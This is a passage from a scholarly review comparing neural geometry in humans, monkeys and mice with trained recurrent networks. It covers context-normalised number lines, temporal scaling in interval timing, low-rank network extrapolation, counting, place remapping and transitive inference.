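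Several features of the experiment could have produced part of the geometry. One is the appearance of the numbers. Numbers in the thirties, for example, all begin with the same digit, so they look alike as well as being close in size. Luyckx's regression controlled for these visual differences, and the effects of magnitude and context remained.

Colour is a more serious concern for the separation between contexts, because each context had its own colour. A table of colour differences explained some of the early activity, but context still had an effect from about 400 milliseconds. Luyckx also trained a classifier to identify the current context from the EEG response to white numbers, then tested it on the response to coloured ones. From about 250 to 750 milliseconds, it did better than the one in three expected by chance.

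The white numbers had the same colour and range in every context, so the classifier could not have relied on either. But participants were remembering the last coloured number while looking at the white ones, and may have remembered its colour too. The white and coloured numbers also came from the same blocks. EEG signals drift slowly over a session, which can make responses within a block resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the task. Luyckx mixed trials from different blocks to reduce this problem, but still considered the analysis preliminary because of it.

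Neither colour nor drift can explain the number lines themselves, because both are largely unrelated to the order of the numbers within a block. Response time could be related to that order, so Luyckx added a table of differences in average response time. These differences affected the EEG at about the same time as magnitude but did not account for the magnitude effect.

The participants' answers present a harder problem. The correct answer to a given number depends on the previous one, but its average over many trials depends on the number's position in its range. In a range of N equally likely numbers without immediate repeats, the number ranked r from the bottom is the larger of the two on a proportion of trials equal to

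(r − 1)/(N − 1).

| Number | "Larger" in 25–35 | "Larger" in 30–40 | "Larger" in 25–40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 35 | 100% | 50% | 67% |

In every range, this proportion rises from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. It is a recentred and rescaled number line, but it describes only the answers. Each pattern in the 38 × 38 table is an average over trials with different previous numbers. A brain signal for the answer "larger", or for the corresponding key press, could therefore produce parallel lines of equal length even if the brain had no normalised code for magnitude.

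Controlling for response time does not remove this signal, because "larger" and "smaller" answers can be equally fast. Adding a table for the average answer would not help either, because with perfect performance it would be the same as the table for relative magnitude. A better test would compare different numbers that received the same answer. If 27 and 34 were still at different places on the line when the answer to both was "larger", the line would contain information about magnitude beyond the answer.

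The timing does not show whether these effects reflect magnitude or people's answers. The magnitude effect in the distances began at about 400 milliseconds, and the map covered 500 to 800 milliseconds, when most people were deciding or pressing a key. The voltage signal between 100 and 300 milliseconds is harder to attribute to the answer and suggests that the brain processed magnitude early, but Luyckx did not measure the angles or lengths of the number lines in that signal.

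### Relative number codes in brain scans

An fMRI study by Kido, Yotsumoto and Hayashi (2025), *Hierarchical representations of relative numerical magnitudes in the human frontoparietal cortex*, separates the judgement from the movement more clearly. Thirty people saw arrays of dots and judged whether each contained more or fewer dots than the average of the preceding arrays. They learned which button meant "larger" only after a delay of three to six seconds, so they could not prepare a particular button press while looking at the dots.

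In three sessions on different days, the arrays used one of three sets of four numbers, ranging from 8 to 15, 12 to 22 or 18 to 32 dots. To test transfer between contexts directly, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the four numbers in one set from patterns of brain activity, then tested whether it could identify the numbers with the same rank in the other sets. The classifier succeeded with activity from the visual, parietal and prefrontal cortex, and its accuracy increased from the parietal areas towards the middle of the frontal cortex.

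Kido and colleagues then compared the activity with tables for absolute magnitude, relative magnitude and a two-way division into "smaller" and "larger". Absolute magnitude explained activity mainly in the visual cortex, but also in a few frontal areas. Relative magnitude explained activity in many parietal and frontal areas, whereas the two-way division described it better in only one area, in the left prefrontal cortex. A two-way signal is therefore less likely to account for relative number codes in general. However, a signal for how confidently people judged an array as larger or smaller could still look like relative magnitude.

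The study provides evidence for recentring but hardly tests rescaling. The largest number in each set was 1.8 to 1.9 times the smallest, so the three sets were almost equally wide on the logarithmic scale the researchers used. Subtracting each set's centre would align them without any rescaling.

*Distributed range adaptation in human parietal encoding of numbers* reports both kinds of change. The researchers varied the range of numbers that people had to estimate and used fMRI to track which numbers each population in the parietal cortex responded to most. When the range changed, these preferred numbers shifted and the tuning curves stretched or shrank predictably. People whose tuning adapted more showed a larger change in the variability of their estimates. In populations tuned to particular numbers, shifting and scaling the tuning curves has a similar effect to recentring and rescaling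 a line.

However, Kido and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cai and colleagues that gives little support to a relative code. The experiment used ranges of 1 to 7 and 1 to 64 dots, and the preferred numbers moved only slightly between the two ranges. Complete normalisation would have required a very large change in the wide range.

### Training a network on the task

Sheahan and colleagues' network had to decide whether each number was more or less than the last number of the same type. Its inputs were "one-hot", meaning each number had its own input unit, set to 1 when that number appeared and 0 otherwise. The inputs for any two numbers were equally far apart, so 25 was as far from 26 as from 40, and the inputs contained no number line.

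The network has to learn the order of the numbers from the training answers. If 26 is "more" after 25 but "less" after 27, the network can reduce its errors by placing 26 between them. It also has to keep the earlier number in its recurrent activity until the next relevant number arrives. In some versions of the task, an extra input identified the current context, much as colour did for people.

Sheahan and colleagues examined the activity of the hidden units after training and found a separate line for each context. The lines were parallel, recentred and of equal length.

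The training answers probably explain the normalised lines. When a block contains numbers from only one range, the average correct answer for each number is its relative position in that range, as in the table of proportions above. A network that outputs its best guess without remembering the previous number would therefore have to recentre and rescale the numbers. Even a network with a good memory represents the answer somewhere in its activity, and averaging that activity over different previous numbers would give normalised lines.

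The objection about answers therefore applies to the network as well as to people, but it is easier to test in the network. A modeller can present any number after any other, keep only the states that lead to the same answer, and check whether the number lines remain.

### What blocking, context cues and memory changed

To find out where the geometry came from, Sheahan and colleagues varied whether each range had its own training block, whether the network received a context cue, and how good its short-term memory was. Luyckx describes the early results, which linked each of these features to a different effect.

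| Feature of training | Effect on the network |
| --- | --- |
| A cue identifying the context | The contexts separated only when this cue was present |
| Ranges in separate blocks | The number lines normalised |
| Loss of some of the input during training | The network used the centre of the context as a guide |

Because the cue stays on throughout a context, it adds the same contribution to the hidden units at every step, which tends to push all the states in that context in one direction. Without the cue, the network would have to infer the context from recent numbers, and it could answer correctly without keeping the contexts apart. The separation between the network's number lines may therefore mostly reflect the cue.

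When trials are blocked by range, 30 is always the smallest number in a high-range block and in the middle of the range in a low-range block. If the ranges are mixed so that the previous number can come from any of them, this difference disappears. With equal shares of the three ranges and no immediate repeats, 30 is larger than the previous number on about 28% of trials and 35 on about 72%, whatever the context cue. A separate centre for each context would then not help the network, and a single absolute scale would suit the task better.

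Impaired memory makes the centre useful. Suppose the network has only an unreliable record, m, of the previous number. A sensible estimate of that number lies somewhere between m and the centre of the range:

b̂ = c + w(m − c),

where w is 1 for a perfect memory and 0 when nothing is left. The decision then depends on

a − b̂ = (a − c) − w(m − c).

When w is 1, the centre cancels out, so the context is irrelevant. When w is 0, only the current number's distance from the centre remains. For values in between, the network should use both, as people appeared to do. This fits Luyckx's suggestion that people used the context to make educated guesses when they had forgotten or missed a number.

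These results suggest that separation and normalisation have different causes. A network that receives a context cue but is given the ranges mixed together might separate the contexts without normalising them. Finding both in the same brain or network therefore does not mean that one produced the other.

The human EEG experiment could not distinguish these causes, because every participant saw the ranges in blocks and in different colours. Another experiment by Luyckx included blocks that mixed two ranges of numbers, and a model with relative scaling still explained people's choices better than one with a single absolute scale. People therefore seem able to normalise without separate blocks, which the early network results would not predict. That experiment measured only choices and used a different task, so the contrast with the network is only suggestive. The difference may arise because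 adults can recognise a range and recall its limits from one trial to the next, whereas the network has to learn from its training answers how to use the range.

### What was and was not matched

People and the network were most alike in their task, which was to compare successive numbers from different ranges. Both developed the same general arrangement of number lines. When memory failed, both could use the centre of the context's range, although people forgot naturally and the modellers impaired the network on purpose.

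| | People | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier knowledge | Years of using numbers | None; learned the order from the task |
| Input | Digits, some of which look alike | A separate unit for each number |
| Activity measured | Voltages from 61 electrodes | Every hidden unit |
| Time | Continuous, in milliseconds | A series of discrete steps |

The difference in learning history matters most for explaining where the geometry came from. The network learned both the order of the numbers and their contexts in the same training. People already had a number line and needed to learn only the ranges, which they did over three practice blocks and the main session. Training on the task was enough to produce parallel, normalised lines in the network, but people may have reached them by adjusting an existing code.

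The time courses are also hard to compare. In people, the signals for visual appearance, context and magnitude emerged at different times over several hundred milliseconds. A network that processes each number in discrete steps has no direct counterpart to this sequence unless the modeller adds enough steps and a rule for converting them into milliseconds. A shared arrangement of lines also doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because different dynamics can produce the same geometry.

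Even if the brain does normalise numbers, it may do so for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Luyckx proposes that normalisation aligns codes so that knowledge can transfer between contexts. But simulations elsewhere in the thesis suggest that normalising numbers within each range also makes decisions more robust to noise that arises late, when the brain combines pieces of evidence. A system could recentre and rescale its number lines for this reason alone, with the ability to reuse a readout as a by-product.

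The experiment did not directly test whether people could generalise. Participants practised all three ranges with feedback and did the same task throughout, using numbers they had known since childhood. Luyckx calls this "near transfer". The EEG match between digits and rewarded images held across different tasks and stimuli, but that comparison was not designed to test normalisation. A stronger test would teach people two new ordered sets with different ranges, give feedback on "more" and "less" judgements in only one, and check whether people with better-aligned neural codes judged the other set more accurately.

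## Time intervals, counts and positions in animals and recurrent networks

The EEG maps of number lines cover a few hundred milliseconds, and each number has one position on them. A single position can't describe the neural activity of an animal that has to wait exactly 1.5 seconds before moving, because that activity must keep changing during the wait and reach the right state on time. Researchers therefore study the trajectory, the path that activity traces through state space.

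Suppose an animal moves when its neural activity has travelled 12 units along a path. At 15 units per second it moves after 0.8 seconds, and at 8 units per second after 1.5 seconds. Halfway along the path, the state is the same in both cases, so a snapshot would not reveal that 0.4 seconds remain at the faster speed and 0.75 at the slower. Knowing what controls the speed also lets us predict what happens at untrained speeds, whereas a table of distances covers only trained conditions.

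### One path at two speeds

Wang, Narain and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses*, trained two monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds after a flash before responding. A coloured shape indicated the interval and whether to respond with an eye movement or a button press. The four combinations came in random order, and the monkeys' average waits were within 40 milliseconds of the target.

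The researchers recorded 416 neurons in the medial frontal cortex, which helps to initiate and time movements. In many older models, a neural clock signal rises steadily to a threshold, but only 11% of these neurons had firing rates that rose in a straight line. Most had complicated firing profiles, which looked stretched on long trials. If a neuron's rate is r(t) at time t on short trials, temporal scaling predicts a rate of r(t × 800/1,500) on long ones. Temporal scaling fitted the neurons' activity better than ramps, oscillations or a fixed sequence of activity.

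If every neuron's profile stretches by the same factor, the population follows the same path more slowly. Only part of the activity scaled this way. On an index where 1 means perfect scaling, the first two principal components scored 0.91 and 0.97, but the third scored 0.20. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for the subspace with the strongest scaling, using only the shortest and longest trials. The speed of activity in that subspace on the remaining trials predicted how long the monkeys waited (R² = 0.87).

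Injecting a drug that silences this part of the cortex made the monkeys' timing worse without slowing their reactions in a simpler task, so the area is necessary for accurate timing. The injection did not test the role of speed specifically, because it also disrupted everything else the area does.

Wang and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to make its output reach a threshold at the right time. The network received a steady cue, stronger for longer intervals, and a brief pulse to start the interval. It developed the same kind of scaling, even when the researchers changed the shape of the output it had to produce.

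The network had two stable states, known as fixed points. The pulse pushed activity out of the first, and it then drifted towards the second. A stronger cue slowed this drift by pushing the units towards the flat ends of their S-shaped response curves, where they react less to one another. For the common curve tanh, the slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only 0.42 at an input of 1. In a simple linear system,

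τ dx/dt = g A x,

where A holds the connections and g is the slope, reducing g from 1 to 0.57 makes everything take 1.75 times as long.

This mechanism led the researchers to expect that, in the monkeys, the level of activity along the direction in which the cue acts would predict the interval, even though activity in that direction does not scale. The recordings confirmed this. Because the researchers had trained the network only on the task, without fitting it to the recordings, the confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two plots. The experiment did not test whether cortical neurons slow down by saturating.

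The cue may come from the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Thalamic neurons that project to the frontal area showed much less scaling. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* describes their activity as steady, at a level that depended on the visual cue, as expected of an input that sets the speed. The caudate, which receives signals from the frontal area, did show scaling. Similar activity in connected areas makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Yang, Inagaki and colleagues (2025), in *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, therefore used perturbations to separate the roles of the frontal cortex and the striatum, which includes the caudate.

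Scaling networks have also predicted human behaviour. *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves with speed* (Hardy, Goudar and colleagues, 2018) reported that its networks timed their responses more precisely, in absolute terms, when they ran faster, and then found the same effect in people.

### Two sets of trajectories for two contexts

Remington, Narain and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Sensorimotor Computations through Rapid Reconfiguration of Cortical Dynamics*, had monkeys measure an interval and then produce one. The monkeys saw two flashes 0.5 to 1 second apart, then had to wait before moving their eyes. In one context the wait had to match the interval between the flashes, and in the other it had to be 1.5 times as long. The context changed after about 100 trials on average, and a cue on the screen always showed which context applied.

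A measured interval of 0.75 seconds in the first context and one of 0.5 seconds in the second both require a wait of 0.75 seconds. If the brain worked out the required wait first, activity could start from the same state and follow the same path in both cases. Alternatively, a steady context signal could shift activity into a different region of state space for each context, with a separate set of trajectories in each region.

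To compare trajectories, the researchers took one as a reference and, for each point on it, found the nearest point on each of the others. If activity reaches a point on the reference after 300 milliseconds and the nearest point on another trajectory after 400, it moves more slowly along the second trajectory. The lines joining nearest points also show the direction in which the trajectories are separated.

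The recordings, from 324 neurons in the upper part of the medial frontal cortex, favoured separate sets of trajectories for the two contexts. From the second flash onward, the trajectories within each context were ordered by interval. They moved at similar speeds at first and then diverged. The two contexts were separated along a direction at right angles to the interval direction. The order was loosely similar in both, as the test showed only that matching directions in the two contexts were less than 90° apart on average.

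Small differences in starting point also predicted the monkeys' errors. When a monkey waited longer than usual after measuring a given interval, its neural activity had already shifted towards the trajectory for longer intervals by the second flash. Variation along the direction that separated the contexts did not predict timing.

Remington and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network on the task. One received the context as a steady input, and the other as a pulse before the first flash. Both learned to produce the right intervals, but only the first formed two clearly separate sets of trajectories. In the second, the trajectories nearly merged into one set, ordered by the required wait. The smallest gap between contexts was 0.4 to 1.6 times the spread of trajectories within one context with the steady input, and 0.003 to 0.04 times that spread with the pulse.

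The monkeys resembled the network with the steady input, which is plausible because they could see the cue throughout. However, their steady input is inferred, since the researchers did not record its source. The network that compared numbers also separated its contexts only when it received a context cue. In both cases, the way the context reaches the network affects the geometry as much as the task does.

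The two sets of trajectories look like a pair of parallel number lines. Activity moves more slowly in the second context, so the same position on each line leads to a different response. A readout given only the positions at the second flash, and not the context, could recover the measured interval but not the required wait.

### Why remembered intervals shift towards the average

The monkeys' waits were less spread out than they should have been. The straight line that Remington and colleagues fitted to the first context gives a wait of about 0.56 seconds after a 0.5-second interval and 0.98 seconds after a 1-second interval. Psychologists call this pull towards the average contraction bias.

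The bias can be a sensible response to noise. As with a half-remembered number, the best estimate is c + w(m − c), where m is now the measured interval and c the average one. If the intervals have a variance of s² and the measurement has a noise variance of n² (assuming both follow bell curves), the weight is

w = s²/(s² + n²).

Noisier measurements therefore bring the estimate closer to the mean. Estimates that combine a measurement with prior knowledge in this way are called Bayesian.

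In *Emergent perceptual biases from state-space geometry in trained spiking recurrent neural networks*, Serrano-Fernández, Beirán and Parga (2024) looked for the origin of the bias by training networks whose units fire spikes, like real neurons, to judge which of two intervals was longer. The networks developed a bias like that of animals, and their trajectories represented the first interval in a distorted form that also depended on earlier trials. The distortion matched a Bayesian estimate of the interval.

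In these networks, the Bayesian estimate was already forming during the first interval and persisted until the comparison, so the memory did not start out accurate and then drift towards the average during the delay. The brain's memory may also be biased. In *Early Emergence of Perceptual Biases in Working Memory* (2025), Serrano-Fernández, Romo and Parga report that the prefrontal cortex does not represent the first stimulus accurately in tasks of this kind.

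If an animal remembered most intervals correctly but occasionally confused one with an interval from an earlier trial, its average response would also shift towards the mean. Distinguishing these occasional errors from a small shift on every trial requires looking at individual trials.

### Low-rank networks and untrained intervals

In *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023) asked which recurrent networks could produce time intervals outside their training range. They compared ordinary networks with low-rank ones, whose connections follow a few simple patterns.

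In a rank-one network of N units, the connection from unit j to unit i has the strength m_i n_j / N, where m and n are two lists with one number per unit. Leaving out the division by N, the lists m = (1, 2) and n = (3, 1) give a table with the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), in which the second row is twice the first. A table made by multiplying two lists in this way is called an outer product. A network of rank R adds R of them together:

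W = (1/N)(m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ + … + m_R n_Rᵀ).

If r is the list of the units' firing rates, a rank-one network feeds back W r = m(n·r)/N, which is always a multiple of m. In a rank-two network, the feedback always lies in the plane of m₁ and m₂, and activity can leave this plane only along the directions of the inputs. A rank-two network with 1,000 units has 4,000 adjustable numbers in its recurrent connections, compared with a million in an ordinary network of the same size.

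The researchers used three tasks. In the first, the strength of a steady cue specified the interval, as in the network of Wang and colleagues. In the second, two pulses marked an interval that the network had to remember and reproduce. The third added a steady cue to the second task, indicating whether the interval came from a short range (800 to 1,550 milliseconds) or a long one (1,600 to 3,100). Rank two was enough for the first task, and the others needed rank three. Both kinds of network learned all three tasks, but they behaved differently outside the trained range:

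| Task | Low-rank networks | Ordinary networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue gives the interval | Stronger cues produced longer intervals | Stopped producing a usable output |
| Pulses mark the interval | Output levelled off near the longest trained interval | Output levelled off in the same way |
| Pulses, plus a cue for the range | New cue values shifted the range of outputs | New cue values had little effect |

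In these experiments, networks therefore generalised beyond their training only when they had both low rank and a steady cue.

The first task shows why. In the low-rank network, activity quickly settled onto a ring in the plane of m₁ and m₂ and then moved slowly along it. Its position on the ring represented the time since the starting pulse, which the readout turned into a rising output. A stronger cue shifted the ring in a third direction and slowed the activity moving along the ring, but hardly changed the ring's shape. The rings for different cues stacked into a cylinder. A cue stronger than any used in training added another ring to the end of the cylinder, where activity moved more slowly and the interval was longer.

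In the second task, the network stored the measured interval as a position on a short line of nearly stable states. Intervals longer than those in training were all stored at the end of that line, so the network reproduced them as about the length of the longest trained interval. Adding the range cue in the third task changed the speed of activity, and with it the range of intervals the network could produce.

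Beiran and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the trained cue. They split its input weights into a part that overlapped with the recurrent connection patterns and a part at right angles to them. The networks still performed well with only the overlapping part, but failed with only the other part. They also built networks with this mechanism by setting the connections directly instead of training them, and these networks could also do the tasks.

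"Extrapolation" here means that the output kept changing smoothly in the right direction, a weaker standard than producing exactly the right interval. In the third task, the range cue stopped working above a maximum value that varied between trained networks. The experimenters also supplied the new cue values, so the results do not show how a brain would choose a suitable value in a new situation.

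### Comparing the low-rank networks with monkeys

Beiran and colleagues then examined recordings from the medial frontal cortex of monkeys that measured and reproduced intervals. The monkeys could tell from the colour of a spot on the screen whether to expect a range of short or long intervals. As in the networks, the direction separating the two contexts stayed fairly stable for at least half a second. When the researchers removed this direction from the data, the two sets of trajectories almost coincided. Activity also moved faster in the context with shorter intervals, starting about 200 milliseconds after the first flash.

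To test how the monkeys adapted, the researchers ran a new experiment in which they replaced one context's range partway through a session with a single interval whose length fell between the averages of the two ranges. The colour of the spot stayed the same. In a version of the network that adjusted its context input after each error, activity should move to an intermediate position on the context axis and take on an intermediate speed, as the monkeys' activity did.

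This result supports the link between the context input and speed, because both measures shifted together when the researchers changed what the monkeys had to learn. But the new interval lay between familiar ones, and the monkeys had time to adjust. Beiran and colleagues say they had no data to test whether animals generalise to new intervals immediately, so the most distinctive result from the networks has not yet been shown in monkeys.

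### Counting past five

Counting also requires a system to keep updating its state, but in steps. *Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations* trained networks on problems with counts of up to five, then tested them on counts of up to nine. At every time step, the networks output the running total and received it back as an input.

The networks succeeded on the longer counts, and their response times rose linearly with the length of the count. Their activity contained two number lines. One quickly retrieved the starting value, and the other moved slowly as the count progressed. Generalisation was best when activity stayed in regions that the network had visited in training and where its dynamics were approximately linear.

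This suggests why the networks can count further. If each added item moves activity by the same amount, the rule learned for going from four to five also takes the network from five to six. Once the units leave the linear region, the steps change size and the count should become unreliable. The paper describes the number lines as consistent with graded number codes in the human parietal cortex, but this is a looser comparison than one with recordings from people doing the same task. The networks also had their running total fed back to them, which a brain would have to do for itself.

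Some tasks avoid this limit. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied recurrent networks that track whether the number of 1s in a stream is odd or even. On tasks like this, networks can sometimes generalise to sequences of any length, which implies that they have learned an algorithm. The network needs only two states, and each new 1 switches between them, so a longer stream never requires a new state. Counting to nine, however, requires a state that a network trained only up to five may never have used.

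### Tracking position at new speeds

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, by Hawes and Nolan (2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion from the work on low-rank timing networks. Their networks controlled an agent that moved along a track and had to stop in a reward zone. A signal marked the zone on half the trials. On the rest, the agent had to work out its position by adding up its speed over time (path integration).

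The researchers decomposed the trained network's recurrent connections into outer products, or modes, ordered from strongest to weakest. Activity in the first two modes closely followed the agent's location. These two modes appeared to perform most of the computation, as a low-rank account would suggest.

The researchers then rebuilt the network using only its strongest modes. Five modes were enough for the agent to earn more than 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, although it often stopped again after the reward zone. It needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99%. At speeds not used in training, it needed more than 128 modes to stop accurately without the signal.

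The weaker modes corrected errors. When the researchers changed the agent's speed for a single time step, the location represented by the first two modes became too high or too low. In the full network, it returned to the correct value on the next step, but the error remained if the researchers removed all the other modes just before that step.

Hawes and Nolan also fixed the first two principal components of activity at chosen values. The agent stopped all along the track when these values corresponded to places in or just before the reward zone, and never stopped when they corresponded to places far from it. The low-dimensional location code therefore controlled behaviour, but the network needed many more connections to keep that code accurate.

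This contradicts the timing results less directly than it may seem. Beiran and colleagues limited the rank during training, so the network had to find a solution with few modes, whereas Hawes and Nolan trained networks without a limit and removed modes afterwards. Training without a limit does not require a compact solution, so removing modes may break a computation that another network could have learned to do with fewer. The tasks also required different kinds of generalisation. In the timing task, a new cue had to produce a new interval, while the agent on the track had to find the same reward zone at unfamiliar speeds, and small errors could build up along the way.

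### Several maps of one track

Mice running along an unchanging virtual track sometimes switch between different neural maps of it. During these switches, which researchers call remapping, many cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation, simultaneously change where on the track they fire. Remapping tends to happen when the mouse slows down, and it may reflect a hidden change in the mouse's state, such as its arousal or attention.

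Low, Giocomo and Williams (2023), in *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*, asked whether tracking position and a hidden state together would produce such maps. They trained 15 networks of 248 units to estimate position on a circular track from a speed signal and to remember which of two states was current. A brief cue marked each change of state. The networks always identified the state correctly, and their position estimates were off by about 8° on average after 300 steps.

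Activity formed two rings, one for each state, and each place on the track corresponded to roughly matching points on both. Changing the state moved activity from one ring to the other without changing the reported position. In the mice, the two maps also formed aligned rings.

The task did not require this alignment. Let x₁ and x₂ be the activity patterns for the same place in the two states, and V the readout weights for position. A correct answer in both states requires only that

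V x₁ = V x₂, or V(x₂ − x₁) = 0.

The patterns can therefore differ in any direction that doesn't affect the readout. The position readout has two outputs, so 246 of the 248 dimensions don't affect it, and the difference could change direction from one place to the next. The second ring could then be tilted or badly distorted, and the readout would still work.

In the trained networks, the difference between the rings was much more constant across positions than it was when Low and colleagues rotated the rings at random within the directions the readout ignored. They suggest that a constant difference is the simplest way to switch quickly. If the difference is the same everywhere, the cue can move activity to the other ring in one step by adding a fixed pattern, whatever the position. However, the networks' rings were not perfectly aligned, as the differences varied along two dimensions, and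 the rings in the mice were also imperfectly aligned.

The same solution extended to more complex versions of the task. Low and colleagues then re-examined the mouse recordings and found a similar arrangement in some sessions with more than two maps. Single cells matched less closely, since the network's units changed their firing rates between maps more often than the mouse neurons did. The hidden state is also better defined in the network, where the modellers chose it and signalled each change. In the mice, the researchers inferred it from the switches between maps and from running speed, so the recordings are not enough to confirm that the two maps exist to track it.

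## Ordered lists and transitive inference

An animal can often perceive the order of numbers or places on a track directly, but it has to learn the order of arbitrary pictures from comparisons between them. Someone who learns that picture A ranks above B, and B above C, can usually infer that A ranks above C without having seen the two together. This is called transitive inference, and psychologists have found it in people, monkeys, rats, crows and pigeons.

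A common version of the transitive inference task uses seven items, A to G. Learners get feedback only on the six neighbouring pairs (AB, BC and so on), and the test adds the other 15. Suppose training has placed the items on a line at 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. A readout can subtract the second item's position from the first's and choose the first item if the result is positive. This gives the correct answer for every pair, including those that never appeared in training. For B and E, the result is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the readout chooses B.

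Pairs that include A or G are a weak test of transitive inference, because A always wins in training and G always loses. Items B to F each win half of their comparisons, so a learner that only counted wins could not order them. Researchers therefore rely mostly on untrained pairs such as BD and CF.

Items on a line also produce a characteristic pattern of errors. If each position has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of a correct answer for two items d steps apart is

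P(correct) = F(d / (σ√2)),

where F is again the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, accuracy is 76% for neighbours and 98% for items three steps apart. People and animals show this symbolic distance effect too, and often do worst on the neighbouring pairs they trained on.

### Comparing positions or reasoning in steps

A person can also answer without a line, by chaining the statements that link B to C, C to D, and D to E. Items further apart in the order should then be harder to compare. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed only 86% of the time.

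*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in the same 40 people. After participants learned the order of seven items from feedback, their accuracy on those items rose with distance. When the items were new and their relations were shown on the screen, accuracy fell and responses slowed as distance increased.

The same reversal appeared in transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Erasing the direction in a network's activity that encoded rank made the network much worse at familiar orders but barely affected its step-by-step reasoning about new ones. Disabling two components that looked up the displayed relations had the opposite effect. A distance effect is therefore a useful clue to which method a system is using, at least when researchers can also check how the system responds to new items.

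People may still arrange new items along a mental line if they have time. In *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 30 people read four statements ranking five colours, then judged one pair ten seconds later. The order changed on every trial. In the inferior parietal cortex, fMRI patterns for the pair AC were more similar to those for BD than to those for CE, even though AC and CE share an item. This suggests that an ordered code formed within seconds. However, responses also slowed from AC to CE, which may explain part of the similarity.

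### Comparing an item with a remembered one

Subtraction is easy for a network that receives both items at once, because each side of the display has its own input weights. Training can therefore give the left item a positive effect and the right item a negative one. Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, trained 200 feedforward models on this version of the task using only neighbouring pairs. All 200 models then answered the untrained pairs correctly by subtraction.

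The researchers then showed the items one after the other, with a delay between them, to recurrent networks of 100 units. Both items now arrive through the same input weights, so if B moves activity to 2 and E then adds −1, the total is 1, which is the sum of their effects rather than the difference. To compute the difference, the network has to reverse the first item's effect during the delay.

Some networks did this by rotating their activity. They had trainable input weights, weak initial connections, and penalties on large weights and high activity. When the first item appeared, activity moved to a point on a line ordered by rank. During the delay, the activity rotated about half a turn, which took B from 2 to −2. Adding E's value of −1 then gave −3, which is the difference between the two items with its sign reversed. The readout could use this to choose B.

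Other networks solved the task without an ordered line at the start of the delay. Kay and colleagues fixed the input weights of some networks at random values, so training could change only the recurrent connections and the readout. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the items lie on a straight line, these networks scored 0.29 at the start of the delay, about the same as random points. With the strongest penalties, they reached 0.73 by the end of the delay. With strong initial connections and no penalties, they reached only 0.39, and 65 of 200 of these networks generalised to every untrained pair. In some networks, the items formed a V instead of a line. Networks that gave the same answers therefore had different geometries.

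Response times distinguished the solutions. The correct answer is certain as soon as A appears, so a decision can be made earlier when A comes first. Most kinds of network amplified the first item's signal during the delay when it was A or G, and they responded faster on these trials than when A or G came second. The networks that subtracted by rotating a line instead weakened this signal and responded faster when A or G came second.

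Kay and colleagues then gave the delayed task to 392 people online, using fractal images and a one-second delay. They analysed the 292 who scored above chance on the trained pairs at the end of training. On their first attempt at untrained pairs without A or G, these people were right 60% of the time, and the 65 who had learned the trained pairs best were right 75% of the time. About 65% of the 292 responded faster when the end item came first. The difference was statistically significant for 48% of them, but for only 6% of those who responded faster when the end item came second.

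This contradicts the networks with the simple subtractive solution, at least as complete models of the task. It is weaker evidence against subtraction itself, because a person who sees A first can prepare to press a key during the delay, whatever method they use for the other items. The best match to people's response times came from networks with trainable input weights, moderate initial connections and light penalties. Recordings during the delay could test the models more directly, because the models predict different changes in the angles between items.

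### Joining two orders

In list linking, a learner first masters two separate orders, such as A to D and E to H. A few trials then show that D ranks above E, which puts all eight items in one order. Monkeys and people can then often judge pairs such as B and G correctly, although neither item appeared in the linking trials.

The difficulty is that each list may already fill the same line. Suppose A, B, C and D lie at 3, 1, −1 and −3, and so do E, F, G and H. D is then at the bottom and E at the top, so a readout will confidently rank E above D. Moving D up by 3.5 and E down by 3.5 corrects that error. The effect on the other pairs depends on what else moves:

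| Items that move by 3.5 | Correct pairs across lists (of 16) | Correct pairs within lists (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8, counting ties as half | 12 |
| D and E | 12, counting ties as half | 10 |
| C, D, E and F | 16 | 10 |
| Both whole lists | 16 | 12 |

Moving only D and E puts D above C and E below F, which breaks two relations the learner already knew. Each list has to move as a unit to preserve all the known relations.

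Nelli, Braun and colleagues studied this problem in *Neural knowledge assembly in humans and neural networks* (2023). Their participants learned two ordered lists of novel objects and then saw a few trials that linked the lists. According to Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, fMRI patterns in dorsal frontal and parietal cortex rapidly rearranged along an elongated shape after the linking trials. This is the result expected from the last row of the table, since the two lists together would then cover about twice the original range.

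An ordinary feedforward network did not relink at first, but Nelli and colleagues got it to do so by adding a learning rule that uses certainty about the relations it has already learned. In the example, a learner that is certain C lies just above D should move C whenever it moves D, but it has less reason to do so if it is unsure how the two are related.

The change may look fast in people partly because it was measured with fMRI. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022) point out in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* that fMRI patterns often shift quickly when people learn new relations, whereas recordings from animals seem to change much more gradually. They leave open whether this reflects a difference between species or an effect of fMRI itself.

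People can also build different orders from the same evidence. Liu and colleagues showed 77 people eight of the 28 possible pairs of eight images. They showed each pair four times, along with how far apart its two images were. They then tested every pair ten times without feedback. Only eight people got every pair right on most tests. Sixty-four of the other 69 each made errors that fitted a single wrong order. One person might consistently place the fourth image below the third and judge all the other pairs accordingly.

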